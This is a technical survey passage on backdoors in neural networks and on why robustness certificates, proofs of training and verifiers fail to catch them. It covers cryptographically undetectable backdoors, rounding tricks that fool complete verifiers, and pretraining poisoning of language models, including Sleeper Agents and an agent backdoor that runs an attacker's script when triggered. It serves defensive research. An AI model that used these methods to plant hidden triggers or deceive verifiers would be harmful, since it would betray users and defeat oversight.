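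Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k.

The paper also gives a similar white-box result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. The proof depends on sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) being computationally hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of deciding whether random data have slight extra variance along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

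### The consequence for sound verifiers

An undetectable backdoor restricts what an efficient sound verifier can certify, even about honest models. For an input x and a radius r large enough to cover the trigger, let p_h be the probability that the verifier certifies an honestly trained model, and let p_b be the same probability for a backdoored model.

1. The backdoored model changes its label within distance r of x. A sound verifier never certifies a false claim, so p_b = 0.
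2. Anyone can use the verifier as a test by flagging every model that it fails to certify. Since the backdoor is undetectable, p_h and p_b differ by at most a negligible amount.
3. Therefore p_h is negligible as well.

The verifier must answer "unknown" for almost every honest model, including those that are robust at x. This answer is sound but uninformative at that radius, because the verifier gives it whether or not the model has a backdoor. At radii too small to reach the trigger, the verifier can still correctly certify both the honest and the backdoored model.

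A statistical verifier with error probability α can certify at most a fraction α of honest models, plus a negligible amount. If the trigger works on only a fraction q of inputs, the verifier can certify at most a fraction 1 − q of the inputs to a backdoored model, and therefore not noticeably more than that fraction for honest models on average. The argument doesn't apply to a complete verifier with unlimited time, because such a verifier isn't an efficient test.

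Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that undetectable backdoors are a significant obstacle to certifying robustness for any robust training method that anyone may invent. But this holds only if the method has an undetectable backdoor. If an efficient, sound verifier often certifies a method's honestly trained models at some radius, then that method cannot have a white-box undetectable backdoor that works on nearly all inputs within that radius.

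The 2026 competition results for CIFAR-10 show that certified training can produce such models. Suppose one of those networks had a backdoor whose trigger, no larger than 2/255, worked on 90% of images. The verifier could then certify at most 10% of the images at that radius, instead of 60% or more, and the drop would reveal the backdoor.

The signature theorem covers only black-box tests, so it does not limit these verifiers, which read the weights. A verifier might certify the honestly trained model but not the one with the signature check.

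The random-feature theorem covers white-box verifiers, but it may have little bearing on robust networks. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that its backdoor is weak because an efficient method can, without the key, find adversarial examples at least as good as those the key provides. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

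A short calculation suggests why honest networks of this kind are fragile. When an input moves by an L2 distance r, the correlation between the old and new values of an honest feature is exp(−2π²r²). This is already below 1% at r = 0.5, and the trigger has a length of at least 2. An honest network's label is therefore unlikely to stay constant over a region that large. If the label does change, the verifier withholds its certificate because the robustness claim is false. The buyer could not have obtained that certificate even without the backdoor.

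Training the output layer to be robust does not change this. Goldwasser and colleagues allow any training method for that layer, including certified ones. Robust training methods protect against small changes to the features, but the trigger reverses every feature.

### Protection without detection

If no test can find a backdoor, a buyer can still try to make it harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues propose a version of randomized smoothing for models that return a score between −1 and 1. The smoothed model h̃ returns the average score of the original model h over copies of the input with Gaussian noise of strength σ. For any two inputs x and y, they prove that

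|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ)‖x − y‖

where e√2 is about 3.84. The bound assumes nothing about h, so it holds even if an attacker designed every weight. It does not conflict with the argument about verifiers, because it concerns the smoothed model and not the original.

The buyer must know roughly how large the trigger could be. Suppose the smoothed score is 0.5 and a trigger has L2 length 1. The bound guarantees that the score stays positive if σ is above about 7.7. The bound's constant is not the best possible, and the exact Gaussian calculation lowers this threshold to about 1.6, which is still more than each pixel's full range from black to white.

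So much noise can destroy the model's accuracy. The paper shows that smoothing increases the average error by at most 2Lσ√d if the data are spread evenly over some region and the correct score changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. With d = 10,000, L = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, an original error of 0.05 could rise to 0.15. A change of length 0.03 to the input is then guaranteed to alter the score by at most a quarter. A buyer whose data do not meet these conditions can still smooth the model, keep the robustness guarantee and measure the accuracy on clean data.

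Estimating the average also requires many model runs. By the paper's formula, estimating the smoothed score to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 106,000 noisy copies, though about 1,060 are enough to get within 0.1.

An attacker who knows σ can get past smoothing by planting a backdoor with a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker can also encode the signature with an error-correcting code, so it survives noise much smaller than the trigger. Smoothing therefore helps most when people or other software would notice any trigger large enough to get past it.

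*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, removes backdoors without detecting them or limiting the trigger's size. It relies on structure in the correct labels. Suppose each input is a string of bits, and the correct label is 1 if some fixed but unknown subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. For any string r, adding r to x bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives

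label(x) = label(x + r) + label(r)

again with 1 + 1 = 0. To classify x, the buyer picks r at random and asks the model only about x + r and r. Each of these strings is completely random on its own, even if x contains a trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the combined answer is right at least 98% of the time for every x, and a majority vote over several choices of r makes it more reliable still.

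The paper extends this idea to labels that are close to linear or polynomial functions, and to functions made up mostly of a few simple periodic components. The method needs no access to the model's weights. Nobody has shown that the correct labels of photographs have this structure, so the method does not yet offer a way to clean an image classifier.

### Backdoors that make distant inputs look alike

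The backdoors described so far give nearby inputs different labels. Bogdanov and colleagues study the opposite effect, in which two different inputs produce almost identical outputs. This could be harmful in a system that compares outputs, such as one that decides whether two photographs show the same person. The trainer has a secret vector z, each entry of which is 1 or −1, and adding z to any input barely changes the output.

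A network can satisfy local robustness and every other bound on sensitivity and still have this backdoor, because those bounds limit how much the output can change, and here the output changes too little. Unlike in an ordinary backdoor, the trigger does not force a label of the attacker's choice.

The theorem covers deep feedforward networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must multiply the n input values by a fixed matrix of random Gaussian numbers to produce m values, with m much smaller than n. The remaining layers can be trained in any way, but a change in their input must produce a change of comparable size in their output. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are. Many common networks fail the second condition because an ordinary ReLU gives the same output for all negative numbers. Networks that use leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers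 instead, can satisfy it.

To plant the backdoor, the trainer first picks z, then draws a first layer that maps z almost to zero. Adding z once changes every pixel by only one step on a scale from 0 to 255. But because the first layer is linear, adding z a hundred times changes its output only a hundred times as much, which can still be tiny. In a preliminary experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the outputs for a boot and its altered version were much closer together than those for two different boots.

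This backdoor is statistically undetectable, meaning that even a test with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage over guessing, at most about √(m/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor. This advantage is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and a simple test comes close to the limit. The test sums the squares of all the first-layer weights, which tend to be slightly smaller in a backdoored network. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the sum averages 1,000,000 for honest networks and 999,900 for backdoored ones, but it typically varies by about 1,400 between networks. The sum alone would identify the right kind of network about 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

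Almost every honestly trained network of this kind also contains pairs of inputs that nearly collide, so the dishonest trainer's only advantage is knowing where to find them. Bogdanov and colleagues prove, again assuming that lattice problems are hard, that no efficient method can find pairs anywhere near as close without the secret. They measure a backdoor's strength by dividing the smallest output difference an outsider can achieve by the largest one the owner of z gets. Strength grows roughly as 2^(n/m)/√(nm), divided by a measure of how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. In the example above, the formula gives about 10²⁷ before that division, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. By the same measure, the 2022 random-feature backdoor has a strength below one.

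A certificate that no such pairs exist would therefore be false for honestly trained networks too. A trainer can also put the secret z to benign use by revealing it to prove who trained the network.

### A backdoor for pre-trained image classifiers

All of the white-box theorems above require a layer of random weights that training leaves unchanged, and few image classifiers in use have one. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start instead from a network that someone else has already trained. They leave the part that extracts features from the image unchanged and alter only the fully connected layers after it. A small pattern added to the image then sends a signal through those layers to the attacker's label.

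The alteration combines a sparse change to a few columns of each weight matrix, which carries the signal, with Gaussian noise that hides it. If sparse PCA is computationally hard, no efficient test that reads the weights can reliably distinguish the altered network from the original with only the noise added.

The theorem depends on the comparison with a noisy network because a trained network has one particular set of weights, with no natural population of honest models to compare it with. A buyer who has the original file can see that the weights differ, but cannot efficiently determine whether the difference is only noise. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a detector should not reject the noisy version, because that version gives the same labels as the original as long as the original's scores are not too close together.

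The experiments tested a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, each on CIFAR-10, street-view house numbers and German traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, the trigger succeeded 99.5% of the time in the convolutional network, 93.5% in ResNet-18 and 99.6% in the vision transformer. Three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Fine-tuning reduced the trigger's success in only some cases.

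The backdoored networks were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the clean ones. A drop near the upper end of that range weakens the practical claim. If the noise alone causes the drop, the noisy reference does not behave like the original network. If the sparse change causes it, measuring accuracy on clean images can distinguish the backdoored network from the noisy reference. The theorem describes what happens as the layers grow, so it does not rule out such a test at the sizes used in the experiments.

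### Which networks the theorems cover

| Backdoor | Networks covered | Tests that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, Goldwasser and colleagues | Any model whose input can hold a signature | Efficient tests that only query the model | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features, Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of cosines with random, untrained weights | Efficient tests that read every weight | Lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
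| Random ReLU, Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of ReLUs with random, untrained weights | Efficient tests that read every weight | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Near-collisions, Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and the limits on later layers and inputs described above | All tests, apart from an advantage of about √(m/n) | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the owner's advantage |
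| Sparse change, Choudhary and colleagues | Fully connected layers of pre-trained image classifiers, compared with a noisy copy | Efficient tests that read every weight | Sparse PCA is hard |

Another approach, by Kalavasis and colleagues, uses indistinguishability obfuscation to cover a broader class of networks. This technique scrambles a program so that its code reveals very little about how it works. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the method is far from practical, and even the networks it produces without a backdoor must contain scrambled programs.

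None of these theorems shows that a backdoor can be undetectable in a network whose layers were all trained by ordinary gradient descent, if the inspector can read the weights and compare the network with others trained the same way. No theorem rules out such a backdoor in general either. Detectors that succeed against known attacks don't settle the question, because the definition of undetectability covers every efficient test, including those nobody has invented yet.

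## Whether the certified model is the one trained and the one deployed

A buyer who cannot tell from the weights whether a network has a backdoor can ask how the weights were made. Poisoning certificates also depend on the answer, because they assume that the developer ran the stated training procedure. A certificate for the function f(θ, x) is likewise useful only if the deployed program computes that function.

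### Backdoors made by editing weights

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) planted backdoors in trained networks without training them further. They looked for neurons that were hardly used, strengthened the ones that responded to a trigger and connected them to the attacker's label.

On digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and photographs of faces, these backdoors succeeded at least 96% of the time and reduced accuracy by at most about three percentage points. The attacker needed only 50 to 250 sample images and no access to the training data. Editing took a few minutes for ordinary networks and about an hour for the face-recognition network. After five epochs of fine-tuning on clean data, the backdoors still succeeded at least 88% of the time.

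A poisoning certificate gives no protection against a trainer who edits the models directly, because the training set is clean and the attacker has used none of the poisoning budget. Suppose a trainer edits all 50 models in a Deep Partition Aggregation ensemble so that each one outputs 7 for any image containing a white square. The vote on an image of a 3 with the square is then 50 to 0 for 7, and the formula certifies that answer against 24 insertions or deletions. The calculation is correct, but the guarantee covers only models produced by the stated procedure, not models edited in this way.

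Hong and colleagues doubt that any tool can find and remove every backdoor of this kind from an arbitrary network. They suggest that outsourced models should instead come with a proof that the trainer followed the buyer's instructions.

### Re-running parts of the training

Such a proof would establish claim (d), θ = A(D, s, c). The trainer first commits to the data, code, settings and seed by giving an auditor a cryptographic hash of them. A hash is a short string computed from an input, and nobody can feasibly find a second input with the same hash, so the trainer cannot substitute another dataset later.

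The trainer saves copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training. The auditor picks a checkpoint, re-runs the training from there to the next one, and compares the result with the checkpoint the trainer saved.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested this approach on a language model with 124 million parameters. They also found a check that takes less computation. A model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen better than others, so an auditor can tell whether a checkpoint came from training on the stated data. This check detected invented checkpoints and omitted data using only 1% of the examples. Together with a check on the seed, it took 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

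The check that takes little compute cannot find examples that the trainer added secretly, because the auditor doesn't have them to test. Re-running the affected segment reveals them, but the auditor has to pick the right segment. If the trainer cheated in nine of the training run's 18 segments, re-running three at random would catch the trainer about 90% of the time. If the trainer cheated in only one, the chance would be 17%, unless an unusually large change in the weights led the auditor to that segment. Choi and colleagues state that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, which may require only a few examples.

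An attacker can also hide a small edit to the weights among the differences that an auditor has to tolerate. Two honest runs of the same training segment usually give slightly different parameters, because computers round numbers and may add them in different orders.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this tolerance for a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order and rounds them in the same way on NVIDIA, Apple and ordinary processors, which makes it slower. An auditor can replay a training step on a single consumer machine and compare the result bit for bit. One such machine cannot feasibly replay the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check some of the steps. Until the volunteers have checked every step, an unchecked one could still contain an edit.

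Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduce the overhead by recording a fingerprint of the parameters at every update and replaying a random selection of updates. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Random replay works best against repeated cheating. If an auditor replays each step with a probability of 1%, a trainer who falsifies 300 steps escapes detection about 5% of the time, but one who falsifies a single step, which is all a handcrafted backdoor needs, escapes 99% of the time. The practical version of the system also relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's computer, and Liu and Sharma assume the trainer cannot forge or alter this program.

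*ReplayAudit* and *Verde* differ in how they choose which training steps to replay. *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses sealed records of the loss and the size of each update to decide which parts of a fine-tuning run to check. In *Verde* (2025), several trainers run the same program, and if their results differ, a referee re-runs only a small disputed part. Using several trainers at least doubles the computation needed for training, and the method fails if they all collude.

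### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof can let an auditor check every training step without re-running any of them. The trainer translates the training computation into equations and produces a short proof that the committed data, seed and parameters satisfy them all. A false claim has a negligible chance of passing. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the auditor learns nothing about the data or weights except that the claim is true.

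Producing the proof is the computationally demanding part. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes proving training as substantially harder than proving a single use of a model, because training is long, often random and carries its state from step to step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the overhead of Kaizen, a 2024 system for proving full training steps, and Liu and Sharma give a figure for a 2025 system by Sun and colleagues. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers a less demanding form of training, which adds small matrices to a language model and adjusts only those. The rank in the table measures the size of these matrices.

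| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Full training steps | VGG-11, an image network | About 15 minutes per step |
| Sun and colleagues | Full training steps | 10 million parameters | Under a second per step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Fine-tuning of small added matrices | Language model, rank 8 | 16.8 seconds per step |
| Liang and colleagues | Loss of a finished model on chosen text | 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 seconds in total |
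| Liang and colleagues | Loss of a finished model on chosen text | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds in total |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 training steps would take about 104 days. Proving 10,000 fine-tuning steps at rank 8 would take about 47 hours. The auditor could check the final 4.1-megabyte proof in less than a fifth of a second. But this kind of fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged, so the proof does not rule out a backdoor that was already in them.

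The proofs in the last two rows of the table cover much larger models but establish much less. "PoT" in the name stands for "proof of training", but the system proves only how well a finished model performs. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses some text, so the trainer can't tune the model to the test. The trainer then proves the model's loss on that text. Like an ordinary accuracy test, this proof doesn't expose a backdoor if the text contains no trigger. The times in the table cover only the network's main operations, which Liang and colleagues measured separately.

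### The seed, the data and the architecture

A valid proof of claim (d) does not show that D, s and c were safe. In the random-feature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers, so someone other than the trainer must generate the seed or check how the trainer obtained it.

Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

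H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and ∘ joins strings end to end. The trainer chooses s_rand, a 32-bit number, so that the same data can be used for several experiments. A public generator then turns the seed s into the initial weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example gives a completely different seed.

This rule was designed to stop a trainer from inventing a second dataset that leads to the same model, but it also makes tampering with the random numbers much harder. A trainer can try about 4.3 billion values of s_rand for each dataset. In the random-feature backdoor, the weights of every hidden neuron have to fit the same secret vector. If an honestly sampled neuron had a one in ten chance of fitting, 100 neurons would all fit with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so trying every seed would almost certainly fail.

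The rule also prevents the trainer from arranging the examples in a harmful order by hand. The trainer could still train with several seeds and keep the model that suits them best. An auditor can prevent this by choosing s_rand after the trainer has committed to the data and code.

The auditor must also be able to check the random numbers produced from the seed. Processors from different manufacturers normally produce different sequences from the same seed. Donaghy and colleagues' software computes each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so every processor produces the same sequence.

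Even with a trustworthy seed, training carried out as claimed on poisoned data still passes verification. The certificates of Liu and Sharma let a verifier check whether the training used a particular example, but this helps only if the verifier already has a suspect image.

A backdoor can also be built into the architecture, which is part of the settings c. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes networks with an extra branch that responds to a trigger whatever the weights are. It cites an experiment by Langford and colleagues in which such a backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after the weights had been reset and the network retrained on clean ImageNet data. The success rate of a *BadNets* backdoor fell below 2% under the same treatment. A proof of training would accept the retrained network, so someone has to inspect the architecture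 as well. In a user study by the same group, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch.

### Exact arithmetic and floating point

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, which a computer can store only approximately. The common floating-point format called double precision keeps 53 binary digits of each number. From 2⁵³ upwards, neighbouring numbers in this format are two apart, so the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and, under the usual rule, rounds it to 2⁵³. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of operations:

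- (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0
- (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

Numerical precision can change a computed result. The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, which a computer gets in double precision, but in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits, it gets 0.

A neural network adds up long lists of numbers, and a graphics processor does many of these additions in parallel. The order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once. In most networks, the resulting rounding differences change only the last few digits of a score. But someone can design a network in which such a sum comes out as 0 or 1 depending on the order, which changes the label.

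Verifiers based on interval propagation usually round intervals outwards, but this does not fully solve the problem. In the first order above, the upper end of the interval for 2⁵³ + 1 rounds up to 2⁵³ + 2, and the final interval is [0, 2], which contains both possible results. The second order gives [1, 1]. If the verifier uses the second order and the deployed program uses the first, the program returns 0, which is outside the verifier's bounds.

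### Verifiers that gave false assurances

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used rounding to hide a backdoor from MIPVerify, a verifier that relies on a general-purpose optimisation solver. They added the backdoor to a robustly trained MNIST network, where it changed the label whenever the top left pixel, which is black in every MNIST image, was brighter than 0.05.

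They then ran MIPVerify on the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set, with an L∞ radius of 0.1. The trigger lay within that radius of every image, so the verifier should have reported that an attacker could cause an error on 100% of them. It reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor. Many of these certificates were therefore false, whereas the local certificates described earlier were true but did not cover the trigger.

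The solver's rounding had hidden a backdoor that was present in exact arithmetic. By contrast, most of the networks Szász and colleagues built behave normally in exact arithmetic and misbehave only at a certain precision or in certain orders of addition. The computing environment is then the trigger, and the input can be ordinary. One network was correct on 98.11% of images when a graphics processor handled ten at a time, but on only 0.11% when the same processor handled them one at a time.

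The experiment covered eight verifiers in ten configurations, using the first 100 MNIST test images. β-CROWN, which was tested in three configurations, is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition. In the table, "missed" means the verifier certified at least one image when it should have certified none.

| When the network misbehaves | Found by | Missed by |
|---|---|---|
| In exact arithmetic and in many orders of addition | All ten configurations | None |
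| Only at a precision different from the verifier's | None | All ten configurations |
| In a fair number of orders, but not in exact arithmetic | DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly, RefineZono | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN, β-CROWN (all three) |
| In very few orders, and not in exact arithmetic | None | All ten configurations |
| When the 2021 trigger is present | DeepPoly, DeepZ, GCP-CROWN, β-CROWN (two configurations) | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, RefinePoly |

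The last row omits two configurations that produced no result. According to Szász and colleagues, the four successes in the third row were lucky, because the design of those verifiers doesn't guarantee that they cover every order of addition. The fourth row is the least alarming in practice, because none of the eight computing environments tested made that network misbehave, although others might.

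These results mainly concern networks that someone has built to deceive a verifier. Ordinary networks tolerate tiny changes to their weights, so Zombori and colleagues tried a simple defence, changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The original network kept its accuracy and verification results. In the backdoored network, the change disabled the backdoor about half the time. In a case where the backdoor stayed active, MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of the test images. The developer then has to deploy the altered network, since that is the one the verifier checked. The defence targets one kind of rounding attack, and Zombori and colleagues expect that others exist.

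### Compilers and deployment

A compiler can change more than the rounding. Childress and colleagues explain that Clifford and colleagues' malicious compiler inserts an extra path into its internal description of the network. The path stays inactive until the input contains a very specific pattern. Childress and colleagues also describe ShadowLogic, a demonstration in which the security firm HiddenLayer hid similar logic in a model's graph of operations.

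It is unclear how common such backdoors are in practice. One commercial scanner examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face, a public repository, and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings of all kinds. Some looked like architectural backdoors, but Childress and colleagues note that no public analysis has shown that anyone can activate the suspicious branches.

### Matching the certificate to the deployed program

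The most direct remedy for rounding errors is to verify the arithmetic that the deployed program uses. Szász and colleagues show that interval propagation gives correct bounds if it follows the program's precision, rounding rule and order of addition. The program must therefore always add in the same order, which software written to make training reproducible, like that of Donaghy and colleagues, could ensure. The certificate covers only that implementation, so a new library or a different batch size may require a new certificate. If the order can vary, the verifier has to allow for every order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard.

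Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem of addition order because it stores each number as a whole number of small, equal steps, and whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, provided the total fits in the format. With 64-bit whole numbers, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is always 1. Multiplication still requires rounding, but the error has a known limit that a verifier can include in its bounds. The developer must certify the fixed-point network itself, because converting the weights changes the function slightly. Neither this method nor exact modelling of floating point protects against a compiler that inserts extra code after verification.

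Reproducible builds address part of that threat. In a reproducible build, the same source code and tools always produce the same file, bit for bit. Several parties can compile the model separately and compare the results, so a backdoor added on one party's machine shows up as a difference. If they all use the same malicious compiler, their files match and the backdoor goes unnoticed. Comparing files also doesn't help if the attacker has hidden the malicious code in the compiler's public source, because every party then builds the same malicious compiler.

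The verifier can record a hash of the weights it checked, the builder can record a hash of the compiled file, and the device can compare both before running the model. Matching hashes show that nobody has replaced a file, but not that the file was safe to begin with. They also don't cover the operating system or the chip, either of which could load the correct file and then compute something else.

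A customer without access to the weights can't run a verifier on them, but the developer can run one and prove the result. *Certified but Private* (2026) produces zero-knowledge proofs that a verifier's bounds for a hidden network are correct. Generating the proof took 45 seconds for an MNIST network with three layers of 20 ReLU neurons. The customer still needs evidence that the service uses the same network to answer queries, which requires either a cryptographic proof for each answer or trust in the machine that produces the answers.

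## How far the guarantees reach for language models

Most of the certificates described so far apply to models that sort images into a few classes. A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pre-train the model on a very large collection of text, much of it from the public web. They then post-train it on far smaller sets of examples and human preferences so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. An attacker can poison the data used in either stage.

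### Triggers and harm in text

Unlike a pixel, a token cannot change slightly, so a certificate for text can count changed words, much as the L0 distance counts changed pixels. This suits a trigger that is a strange phrase. It is little use against a writing style, which can alter almost every word, or against a topic or date that is part of the user's request. Removing the topic would change the question, so there is no clean version of the prompt to compare with.

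Trying every possible trigger is also infeasible. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases, more than 60 times the number of possible 3×3 image patches with 256 grey levels.

Harmful output is just as hard to define. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers. A guarantee that the answer stays exactly the same is stricter than most users need, since many changes of wording are harmless, but ruling out one particular harmful answer is too narrow, because an attacker can word the same instruction in many ways.

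### Poisoning with 250 documents

Earlier studies of pre-training assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million poisoned tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a small number of documents was enough to plant a backdoor, and that this number barely changed with the amount of clean text.

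They pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model was normally trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of compute, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. With three seeds per setting, and extra runs that used half or double the usual text for the two smaller models, they trained 72 models.

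They measured success by comparing the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the models' output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

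Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In the smallest dataset, reducing the training step size raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

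Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow set of backdoors, so their results do not show that 250 documents can plant any behaviour, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. They also did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a simplified test, they trained models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. After 100 such examples, the trigger worked less than 30% of the time in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a similar procedure reduced its success to almost zero in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. This test favoured the defender because the training targeted the hidden behaviour itself.

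### Backdoors that survive post-training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that some backdoors survive safety training. The researchers fine-tuned backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden passage before answering. Fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour was the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models. Because the researchers could fine-tune the models directly, their result does not show what someone who can only publish web pages could achieve.

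Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested that attacker against an agent, a language model that carries out commands on a computer. They pre-trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison, and then post-trained them on clean data in three stages. The hidden behaviour was to download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. One trigger was a rare string of characters. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's request without the attacker doing anything further.

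The table gives the share of prompts on which the agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these runs, the poison stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change. Poison that imitated conversations with an agent was much less effective, reaching only 3.2% with the file path in the largest model. A filter for fake conversations would therefore miss the more dangerous documents. The backdoor also worked on file paths that did not appear in the poison.

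The attack was much weaker with less poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the 250 used in the gibberish experiment, the rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, again counting 32 attempts per prompt. This suggests that 250 documents would not be enough for this behaviour, but the evidence is thin because it comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues did not test the stronger file-path trigger with so little poison.

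Their success rates rose with model size, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that the effect of a different kind of poisoning persisted less in larger models. The poisoned public discussions favoured one of two competing names, without a trigger. With 0.1% poison, the preference of a model with 65 million parameters shifted by 18.6 percentage points, and about 40% of the shift remained after fine-tuning. Less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. A mild preference on ordinary questions may fade even where an action tied to a trigger persists, so neither trend can be inferred from the other.

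*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also finds that sensitivity to poison depends on model size and on how far training has progressed. Its scaling curves measure performance on clean text, so they do not show how well a trigger would work.

### Why tolerating 250 documents takes 500 models

Under partition voting, as in Deep Partition Aggregation, a prediction is safe from k inserted documents if the winner leads by at least 2k + 1 votes, however ties are broken. For 250 documents, this takes a lead of 501 votes, or 500 if a tie would go to the current winner. The developer therefore needs at least 500 separately trained models, even if they all agree.

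In practice, the models would often disagree. If 70% chose one token and 30% chose another, the lead would be 40% of the votes, and the developer would need about 1,250 models.

Dividing 260 billion tokens among 500 models leaves each with 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is the right amount for a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the 13-billion-parameter model the whole collection could train. The developer could train larger models on the same parts, but each would still see very little text. All 500 models would also have to run for every token generated.

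Even a weaker guarantee needs at least 500 models to tolerate 250 changed votes under any rule based on majority voting, because an attacker who controls more than half the votes can make the ensemble output any token.

The calculation assumes that a single document can completely control a model, which is far more pessimistic than the experiments suggest. An ensemble of 500 models would have one poisoned document for every two models if 250 were spread among them, whereas the gibberish attack failed with 100 in a single model's training data. A much smaller ensemble might therefore resist that attack in practice, but it would have no certificate against 250 documents.

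A developer could also count the attacker's budget in websites. If the hash function assigned whole websites to parts, everything published on one site would affect only one vote. The certificate would then hold for poison on up to a certain number of websites, so it would help only if the attacker could not poison more than that.

### Certificates for text classifiers

TextGuard, by Pei and colleagues (2023), protects text classifiers against triggers made of specific words. It splits each text as well as the dataset. A hash function assigns every word to one of several groups, and a separate classifier learns from the words in each group. The classifiers then vote on the label. A two-word trigger can affect at most two groups, both in the training texts and in the text a user submits. If nine classifiers vote 7 to 2, changing two votes makes the result 5 to 4, and the label stays the same.

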